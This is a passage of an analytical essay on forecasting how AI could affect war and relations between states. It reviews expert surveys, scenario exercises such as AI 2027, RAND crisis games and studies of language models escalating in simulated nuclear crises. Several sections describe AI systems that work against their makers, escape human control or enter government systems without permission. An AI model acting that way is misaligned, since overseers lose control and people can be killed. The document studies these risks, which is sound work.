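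The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. The experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50 per cent, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century.

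Panellists are also asked to predict what other panellists will agree on, and answers to such questions are easy to misreport. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first panel report after critics found an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

The panel may still be underestimating progress. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes an earlier round, which asked about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent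 in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. This result deserves less weight because it represents only five problems out of 15.

### What can we say about an unpredictable event?

Some guesses about AI are better than others, even though the record of prediction is poor. In 2011, after uprisings across the Arab world had surprised most governments, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that his analysts had often warned of forces that could cause unrest in Tunisia and Egypt. The fragility of those governments was predictable, but the analysts could not have known that the suicide of a Tunisian fruit seller would set off the unrest.

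Even when each possible trigger is unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs may be high. Suppose 100 different incidents could start a crisis and each has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An analyst could confidently advise a government to expect an incident without knowing which would come first.

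People can also prepare for a disaster without knowing when it will happen. Gardner and Tetlock compare the earthquake that killed 181 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 with the somewhat larger one that killed hundreds of thousands in Haiti a year earlier. Nobody predicted either earthquake, but New Zealand had built to withstand earthquakes and Haiti had not.

This reply has limits. The forces that Clapper's analysts described had been present for decades, so a warning based on them would have been a false alarm almost every year. Kuran's two societies also show that fragility can be hidden. A claim that a system is fragile is most useful when it rests on something measurable that varies. For AI, this might be how many minutes officers have to check a warning before an automated system responds, or how many of a country's hospitals depend on one foreign supplier.

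### Could anything count against the claim?

A sceptic can object that nobody could refute a claim of unforeseeable danger, because a disaster would confirm it and the absence of one could just mean the danger is still to come. Such a claim would fail Popper's test that a scientific theory must rule something out. It could also justify unlimited spending. Sarma and colleagues note that people can defend every extra precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

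The objection is right about the general claim, so anyone who makes that claim should replace it with narrower ones that could be proved wrong. One test would ask experts now to list the 50 most serious ways in which AI could damage relations between states. Ten years later, judges would check how many of the serious crises involving AI had been on the list. If 18 out of 20 had been, most of the dangers would have been foreseeable. The experts would have to specify who would do what in each entry, because a phrase like "cyber conflict" would match almost anything. The judges would have to be independent, because Tetlock found that many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

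A second test would be to hold forecasting tournaments on AI's political effects, such as changes in alliances, arms purchases and trade restrictions. If forecasters were well calibrated three to five years ahead, and clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change, the claim that these effects are unusually hard to foresee would be difficult to defend.

Researchers could also compare places and periods in which governments adopted AI at different speeds. If fast adopters had no more accidents, confrontations or policy reversals than slow ones, that would be evidence against the idea that speed creates the danger.

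As with nuclear war, years without a major AI-related war would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one person puts the chance of such a war at 30 per cent per decade and another puts it at 3 per cent. A decade without one is only 1.4 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first (0.97 ÷ 0.70), and three such decades are less than 3 times as likely. Near misses are more common than wars, so they can provide evidence sooner. If investigators examined a few hundred military incidents and found that AI had hardly ever misled an officer or shortened the time for a decision, that would be stronger evidence of low risk than ten years without a war.

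## How can scenarios be used to study risks that have no track record?

Researchers have no track record for estimating how often advanced AI leads to war, but they can use scenarios to work out how it might, and what they would expect to see beforehand. A scenario is a causally connected account of one possible future, which need not be the likely one. The fullest case for using scenarios in social science is *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), by the political scientists Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber.

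Physics has easier problems than political science because physicists can often isolate a system and repeat an experiment, which nobody can do with a state. Bernstein and colleagues thought political scientists should imitate evolutionary biologists, who can explain how a species arose but can't predict which species will exist in a million years. They proposed that political scientists stop trying to predict single outcomes and use theory to think through several possible futures, a method they called forward reasoning.

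### Forward reasoning

A team studying how AI might change relations between the United States and China by 2030 could begin by separating the driving forces that will hardly change from those that are hard to predict. Both countries will almost certainly still have nuclear weapons in 2030, and Taiwan will probably still make a large share of the most advanced chips, because new plants take years to build. It is much less certain how far Chinese AI will lag behind American AI, or whether either government will believe that a small lead could become permanent.

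The team then writes several stories that combine the uncertain forces in different ways and give a cause for every step. In a "fast follower" story, Chinese companies copy each American advance within months, and the Chinese government concentrates on using AI widely rather than on being first. In a "closing window" story, export controls on chips widen the gap to more than a year, and Chinese leaders decide that they must act over Taiwan before the United States becomes too strong. The team takes these causes from theory. The closing window story is based on the commitment problem, and the fast follower story resembles Ding's account of how countries gain from spreading a technology.

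Next, the team looks for observations that would separate the stories. A prediction that American companies will release better models doesn't help, because it holds in both. The lag between an American model and the first Chinese model to match it is more informative. If a lag of over a year has a 60 per cent chance in the closing-window story and a 10 per cent chance in the fast-follower story, observing one multiplies the odds of the closing window relative to the fast follower by six. If the chances were 60 and 50 per cent, it would multiply them by only 1.2.

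The team revises its set of scenarios as evidence comes in, and may learn most from evidence that fits neither scenario. If the lag shrank and Beijing still moved forces towards Taiwan, the team would have missed a driving force, perhaps one unrelated to AI.

The freedom to revise scenarios is also a weakness, because a team can make any scenario fit new evidence by adding a twist. Forward reasoning tests a theory only if the team writes down in advance which observations would distinguish the scenarios, and then drops the scenarios that don't match what happens.

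### Two ways to build a set

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to choose two uncertain dimensions and combine them. If AI progress can be slow or fast, and one country or several can lead it, there are four scenarios to write. Busy officials can take in four scenarios, but their usefulness depends on the choice of dimensions. If trust between governments matters most and is not one of the two, the scenarios may not cover it.

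Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more factors. The team lists each factor with its possible values, then removes inconsistent combinations. This example has four factors with three values each.

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Stalls; steady; accelerates |
| States at the frontier | One; two; many |
| What rivals see of each other's programmes | Nothing; some; nearly everything |
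| Agreements between them | None; voluntary promises; a treaty that inspectors enforce |

Four factors with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The team might rule out a stall with only one state at the frontier, because a stall gives rivals time to catch up. That pair of values appears in nine combinations, so 72 remain. The team might also rule out a treaty that inspectors enforce between rivals who see nothing of each other's programmes. That pair also appears in nine combinations, but the first exclusion already removed one of them, so removing the other eight leaves 64.

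Sixty-four scenarios are too many to read, so the team groups similar ones and writes up a few that differ a lot. It should also record why it ruled out other combinations, because some reasons are stronger than others. A scenario with inspectors who see nothing contradicts itself. But the claim that a leader would lose its lead in a stall is a guess, since a leader that controlled most of the chips might stay ahead for years. The team removed a ninth of the possible futures because of this guess alone.

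### Four exercises on advanced AI

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups applied these methods to AI and world politics. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) described eight futures for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI* in July 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

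| Exercise | Outside advice | How the authors built it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts | Two dimensions, with two and four values | Eight worlds, without dates |
| Centre for Future Generations | 20 experts, none directly from industry | Morphological analysis of nine yes-or-no factors | Five scenarios with two endings each, running to between 2028 and 2032 |
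| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | Three factors with five, two and three values, giving 30 combinations | Five snapshots of 2030 |
| *AI 2027* | Feedback from over 100 people | One story written in order, with a fork near the end | Two endings |

None of the first three sets shows how likely its futures are. Pavel and colleagues looked for the outcomes with the greatest impact, including improbable ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods and decided against it, yet one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". That may well be true, but it needs support from evidence about AI, because counting outcomes among ten endings chosen for their relevance doesn't show how likely those outcomes are.

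Some of the other findings also follow from the design. Pavel and colleagues conclude that the degree of centralisation, meaning whether one actor or many develop AGI, is crucial in determining who gains power. They had made centralisation one of their table's two dimensions because their interviewees thought it mattered. The other dimension is the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. All four outcomes appear under both centralised and decentralised development, so the table alone is no evidence that centralisation decides the outcome. The only support for that conclusion comes from the arguments in the text.

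Those arguments are the more useful part. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners identify the assumptions behind a plan and then look for signs, or "signposts", that one is failing. In the scenario "The New '90s", American AGI gives the United States the kind of dominance it had after the Cold War. This requires that rivals stay more than a year behind, that AI help attackers more than defenders so that Washington takes direct control, and that export controls or good security prevent copying. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and small states. A government could watch the cost of training a leading model, and the time before others match it, to see which of these worlds it was heading for.

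### How an assumption can remove the danger

The Centre for Future Generations published its scenario method in unusual detail, so outsiders can check which futures it removed. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or does not, giving 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It excluded, for example, every future in which the United States and China race for a decisive advantage in AI but AI cannot speed up its own research at least threefold. The Centre reasoned that AI would probably not become such a high security priority without those gains. Ruling out one pairing of values for two yes-or-no factors removes a quarter of all combinations, here 128.

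It is doubtful that scenarios about relations between states can leave out futures in which AI proves less powerful than expected. Governments also act on what they expect AI to do, as the United States did with its chip restrictions in 2022, so two governments could come close to war over a technology that turns out to be less powerful than they feared.

Another factor is whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. This yes-or-no factor has no separate category for a world in which China leads. The Centre also explains that it left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, but its published rules instead exclude the combination in which safeguards against misuse fail. The finished scenarios include such a failure, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up.

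Expert feedback corrected a bigger problem, the first draft's assumption that a state-backed AI race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers of the Centre's draft argued that the two powers might instead settle into a long, wary rivalry, and the published scenario has both a "Hot war" and a "Multipolar world" ending. A team that stopped at the first draft could have mistaken its assumption for a finding.

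In the Canadian exercise, Cass-Beggs and da Mota set aside every future in which AI in 2030 is at roughly human level. They expected such a state to be brief, because companies could run many copies of an AGI at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. Their scenarios therefore include "Precarious Precipice", where AI is advanced but still short of AGI, and worlds that already contain superintelligence, but nothing in between. In one of these worlds, "Hypercompetition", two or more actors control superintelligent systems, and they consider the danger of war especially high early on, before the balance has settled. That early danger is a transition risk in the strict sense, and scenarios that all describe a single year are badly suited to studying it.

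### What the scenarios leave out about relations between states

"Mushroom Cloud Computing", the last of RAND's eight futures, comes closest to the bargaining model of war. China sees the American lead in AI growing, fears economic strangulation and the loss of control at home, and takes radical action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, but add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated into the world economy. They give China a motive for war but say little about negotiation, and don't explain what the United States might have offered or why China would not have believed the offer.

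Pavel and colleagues place this future in a category they define as having "no impact on geopolitics", because development halts before AGI exists. In the other future in that category, "The Corked Bottle", both great powers secretly evade a treaty. Both stories contradict the definition and suggest that competition over AGI could do great harm even if nobody ever built it.

RAND's outcomes also measure power from an American point of view. Pavel and colleagues recognise that the United States and its adversaries could both gain power relative to the rest of the world, but they include this possibility in the outcomes where one of the two does better. As a result, no separate scenario covers a world in which India, Brazil or the African states fall behind both.

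The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios give other countries, especially European ones, a larger role. Its "Silicon blackmail" ending illustrates the danger of depending on foreign computing. Europe has come to rely on a few American AI companies, which suspend their services when Brussels refuses to weaken its regulations. In "Unstable pause", Washington and Beijing have agreed not to release more powerful models. In 2031, the American president allows a limited pilot for scientific research, and China starts its own within days. Both governments call the pilots confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race. The scenario shows how an agreement can erode without either side openly breaking it, though it doesn't cover what happens when one side wins the race.

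Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they mostly left out the geopolitical context, including alliances and existing conflicts, and they invite readers to vary it. But two superintelligent powers in a Taiwan crisis would be in a very different position from two that had just signed a trade agreement. Their most useful point about states comes from "Precarious Precipice", where adopting AI either too slowly or too fast is dangerous, and countries may be unable to stay at a safe level unless their competitors agree to the same limits.

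### *AI 2027* and its grading

*AI 2027* is much more detailed. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. In early 2027, China steals one of its models, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both sides reposition forces around Taiwan. Later that year, evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest system is working against its makers. In one ending, the race continues and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down, regain control and reach a deal with China. Most other countries are bystanders, with little chance to mediate, change sides or sell what they have to the higher bidder.

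AI 2027 includes numbers so that readers can check its story, which makes it partly a forecast. Its authors chose 2027 as an especially plausible year for the breakthrough, though Kokotajlo's own median date at publication was 2028. In early 2026, they graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at roughly 65 per cent of the story's pace. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best published scores that summer were about 75 per cent. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track.

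In the story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. A year's delay would matter a lot to a government deciding when to act, but it would not change the order of events.

Although the authors graded their own predictions, their finding that they expected progress too soon is fairly credible. But the grading mainly covers technology, because the predictions for 2025 were mostly about models, money and computing power. The theft, cyberattacks and military moves come later in the scenario, so the grading gives almost no support to the political half of the story.

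Other scenarios can also be checked because they include dates. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", progress has slowed markedly by late 2026 and investors have lost interest in ever larger models. Epoch AI's index was still rising steadily in September 2026, so the scenario got the timing wrong, although a plateau could still come later. RAND's scenarios can't be checked this way because they have no dates.

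### The evidence against scenarios

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). Readers tend to judge a scenario by how well its steps fit together, so a well-written one can seem more likely than it is.

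The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended. The forecasters gave the more detailed scenario a probability more than three times as high, even though it couldn't happen without the suspension.

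The 17 per cent is the chance of reaching the event by that one route. A war over AI could also start through a blockade, a false alarm or a sabotaged data centre, so the low probability of one long story does not show that the event at its end is unlikely.

But thinking through many scenarios also leads people to assign them too much probability in total. In the study of expert judgement described in the previous section, Philip Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios for the futures of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and Japan. As they considered each possibility in detail, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The exercises did not make their forecasts more accurate. The flexible "foxes", who had forecast better elsewhere, were more prone to this error than the "hedgehogs",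 apparently because they could see how almost any story might come true.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100 per cent would not correct estimates inflated by vivid scenarios. An expert might begin with a 70 per cent chance of peace and a 30 per cent chance of war, read three vivid stories about how a war could start, and give them probabilities of 20, 15 and 15 per cent. With peace still at 70, the total is 120 per cent. Dividing each number by 1.2 brings the total back to 100, but the estimated chance of war has risen from 30 to about 42 per cent without any new evidence.

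Lebow, who had made the case for scenarios with three co-authors, found much the same thing in work with Tetlock published in 2001. They asked specialists to consider how the Cuban missile crisis might have ended differently. Imagining several specific ways it could have become violent led the specialists to give those endings a higher total probability than they gave violence as a single category.

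### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to widen attention, and that reading them as forecasts is a misuse. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, presents its four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions rather than predictions. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in 1962 that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable and so never consider it seriously. If officials have given a danger no thought, a story that makes them overrate it slightly could still leave them better prepared.

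This is a good reason to write scenarios, but a disclaimer does not protect readers from the effect Tetlock found. His experts knew they were working with scenarios, and their probability estimates rose anyway. A sensible precaution is to have one group write the stories and another, which has not spent weeks on them, estimate the probabilities from a plain list of events.

The evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions is thin and comes mostly from business. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people's ranges of uncertainty changed after they constructed scenarios, and the effect depended on how coherent the scenarios were. Wider ranges are useful because experts are usually overconfident. In a 2013 experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less likely to change their choice when the same options were worded differently. These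 benefits came from short exercises, and neither study examined how a government acted in a crisis.

Advocates of scenario planning often cite the oil company Shell, whose planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before one occurred in 1973. This reportedly helped Shell's managers react faster than their competitors. Much of this account comes from the planners themselves, and companies misled by their scenarios have had less reason to publicise their experience. *AI 2027* attracted attention, and US vice president JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, but it is unclear whether it changed any decision.

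Canada is a rare case where we can see what a government did after a scenario exercise. Security and intelligence officials took part in the March 2025 workshop, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded that governments should immediately start preparing for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. In June 2026, Canada published a new AI strategy. According to Policy Forum Politique (2026), a series of expert opinions on Canadian national security, the strategy covers the economic benefits of AI at length and supports some sovereign capabilities, but does not address security or military questions. The workshop may have influenced classified plans, or officials who failed to persuade their colleagues. But its main recommendation was missing from the strategy published fifteen months later, the public document where one would most expect to find it.

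Making decisions in a crisis is much harder than reading about one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants face an invented AI emergency and have to work out what it means for American security.

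## What can crisis games and simulations show?

In a crisis game, people play decision-makers in an invented emergency and must decide what to do with little time and incomplete information. Unlike in a written scenario, where the writer decides how every government behaves, the players may do something the designer never considered. Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, remarked that even a very imaginative person can't list the things that would never occur to them.

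Disagreements between players are also useful data. If half of a group wants to call Beijing and the other half wants to send warships, an observer can find out what each half believes about the crisis, and so which beliefs lead to which policies.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises usually simulate the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Between 10 and 16 players meet for two hours, without preparation, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate any real office-holder. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

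Each exercise has two turns. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared. They then advise the president on how to respond. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done to prevent it.

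A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then compare notes from several runs, looking for the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had already written. Some of these findings are the analysts' inferences, because the notes include needs that players only implied.

RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out at about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. The reports on three of the scenarios (Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift) cover 20 runs in total.

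### Advice that depended on what players believed

In Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support. Over six runs, Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

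This fits the commitment problem, and suggests that a government's fear of falling permanently behind can come from its definition of AGI. An official who takes AGI to mean software that matches a competent office worker might think the government has years to respond, while one who takes it to mean a system that rapidly improves itself might think it has weeks. The two could give the president opposite advice even if they agreed on every fact in the intelligence report.

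Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

Players in all four runs argued about who was behind the first attack, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. They reasoned that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to act quickly to pre-empt further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, Washington might want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would need to cooperate at once to lock down networks. A wrong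 attribution could lead the United States to mobilise against China over an attack that was also hitting China, and Beijing could take the mobilisation as preparation for a strike.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four groups wanted to cooperate with China and suggested setting up a private channel for this in advance. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but could not agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

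*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a crisis game with 119 participants. In the game, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had strengthened existing biological threats or fundamentally changed them. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

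*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that RAND also helped run, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a government failure. In the second turn, another developer published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government no longer had the influence it had held over the first developer. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

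In several of these exercises, governments had no independent way to check what an AI system could do or had done. Players in Two Moonshots had to judge claims about a Chinese programme and an American company's model. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to analyse the attacking agents quickly, but noted that most of the necessary talent was in private companies. The European officials had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. The teams used much the same method, so their results aren't fully independent, but the same gap appeared in different crises and different countries.

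RAND has also had players take the roles of business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on a public discussion site. In a related report, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five exercises, interviews and earlier research to suggest what such organisations could do if governments are too slow. Large customers, investors and insurers could demand evidence of safety before buying, funding or insuring an AI system. Smaller companies could keep a list of where they use AI and make sure staff can override it in important decisions. Unions and employers could plan for job losses. The report doesn't identify which suggestions came from the exercises, so it is hard to tell what the exercises added.

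### Intelligence Rising

Everyone on RAND's simulated Principals Committee represents the US government, so the exercise can show how American officials might argue among themselves, but not how Chinese leaders would respond to their decisions.

In Intelligence Rising, an earlier series, rival teams lead governments and technology companies. Over several turns, they decide which AI capabilities to pursue and which policies to adopt. The game covers years of AI development rather than a single emergency, so players face the results of their earlier choices. For example, a company that rushes a system into use may force its competitors to do the same on the next turn.

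Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 of these games over four years. They found that races to develop AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also found that players struggled to reconcile the interests of companies with those of countries, and that AI capabilities could change very quickly.

These findings rest on what the game's three senior facilitators recalled in structured interviews with a specialist. People who expect AI races to be dangerous may remember the games that went badly more easily than the ones that didn't. The rules also influence the result. If they reward the first team to develop a capability, the players will probably race for it, and their behavior will reflect the rules more than how governments act. Changing the reward and seeing whether the players still race would be a stronger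 test.

### Language models as players

Researchers can also have language models play the states, which makes a game easy to repeat. The best-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their armed forces, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

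Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the players were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The harmony is a serious weakness in a substitute for human players, since the RAND exercises were most informative when players disagreed.

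Research from 2025 suggests that escalation depends heavily on which models researchers choose and how they set them up. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested seven models on foreign policy decisions and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. The models also tended to recommend less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter made two simple, non-technical changes to Rivera and colleagues' design, and escalation fell substantially.

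Newer models can still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. This suggests that time pressure may increase escalation, but the evidence comes from one model in a small number of games, and more capable models have appeared since.

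Human leaders probably wouldn't behave as the models did, which makes the results less alarming. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American war games played between 1958 and 1972 and found that senior players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The simulations are better evidence about what an AI adviser might recommend to a government, because the researchers test the adviser itself. But an official could ignore the advice, and a ministry would probably give the model different instructions from the researchers'.

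Some exercises combine people and models. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing. The designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Using such an agent may be better than asking an American to guess what a Chinese official would do, but it can learn only from operations that outsiders have discovered, and China has not yet faced a crisis over AGI.

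### Possible outcomes and likely ones

One game can show that an outcome is possible, in the sense that well-informed people could choose it for reasons that made sense to them. Showing how likely it is takes much more evidence. Something that happened in all four runs of Robot Insurgency might still happen in only about half of such games, because an event with a 47 per cent chance has about a 5 per cent chance of happening four times in a row. Something that never happened in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising could still happen in up to about 7 per cent of such games. Members of a group influence one another, so the 119 people who played Viral Uplift provide at most ten independent observations.

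To apply those estimates outside the games, we also have to assume that real leaders would behave like the players. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND and other organisations. The organisers mostly invited people who worked on AI or whose agencies it might affect, so a real cabinet could know much less about AI or take the danger less seriously. The European exercises add players of other nationalities, but they don't show how officials in China, India or Russia would react.

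Designers also choose the crisis. If a game starts after AI agents have escaped human control, players can't learn from it how likely such an escape is. RAND's analysts look specifically for missing capabilities and plans, so it's not surprising that every report recommends more preparation. An exercise could test whether players really think the preparations are worthwhile by giving them a fixed budget and making them choose between, for example, an AI response centre and more submarines.

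Nobody dies if a player in a crisis game makes a mistake. This might make players more reckless than real leaders, or more cautious if they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. A two-hour game also leaves out exhaustion, domestic politics and time to reconsider. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and President Kennedy's advisers changed their minds during it.

A game can still predict events correctly. In 1964, senior American officials took part in two war games about Vietnam, Sigma I and Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up the war in the South. The United States began sustained bombing the next year, with much the same result. This is an impressive success, but it's not clear how many other games were wrong and have been forgotten. It also shows that officials can ignore a good warning, even one from a game that some of them played.

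Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as preparedness rather than prediction. An exercise can reveal that no one knows whom to call in Beijing, just as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit. A cheap fix, such as a list of contacts, is worth making even if the crisis is unlikely. Expensive measures are harder to justify without some idea of how likely the crisis is, since the money could protect against something else.

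### Games as experiments

Researchers can learn more by running two versions of a game that differ in only one respect. The game's artificiality affects both versions, so the difference between their results may be more trustworthy than either result alone. For example, in Erik Lin-Greenberg's experimental war games, players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

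In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a war game with 580 players to study a danger close to those of AI. They varied whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. They found little evidence that vulnerable teams struck first to avoid losing the ability to retaliate, though many theorists would expect them to. Teams that were overconfident in their ability to hack the other side posed a greater danger, because they launched more aggressive attacks on its forces. Vulnerability instead encouraged teams to automate nuclear decisions or delegate them to lower-ranking commanders.

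Smith and colleagues plan something similar. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, they may let players identify the attacker quickly, or improve the protection of critical infrastructure, to see how much each would help. They made small changes to the scenario over the first four runs, but for this comparison they would need to keep the rest of it fixed and assign similar players to each version. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. If only one of those groups had been able to identify the attacker, nobody could tell whether a difference in their advice came from that ability or from their jobs.

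The same method could test whether speed itself makes a transition dangerous. Researchers could give every group the same intelligence about a rival's AI programme, but tell half of them that the rival will pull ahead in a month and the other half that it will take five years. Suppose 60 per cent of the one-month groups and 30 per cent of the five-year groups recommend military action. Researchers would need about 42 groups of each kind, or about 1,000 people at 12 players per group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large by the usual statistical standard. That is a lot of officials to recruit, but if RAND has already run hundreds of exercises, an organisation willing to repeat one scenario rather than write new ones could do it.

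## Can early-warning methods detect a danger while it is forming?

Early-warning methods can detect some dangers to peace, but they work best on dangers that resemble past ones. Statistical models are fairly good at forecasting where a war will continue and much worse at forecasting where one will start. Methods from ecology and physics look for signs that a system is becoming fragile, whatever might eventually upset it, but nobody has shown that these methods work on relations between great powers. In 2026, AI agents got into government systems without permission, and several governments learned of it weeks or months later from the companies running the agents.

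### Forecasting armed conflict

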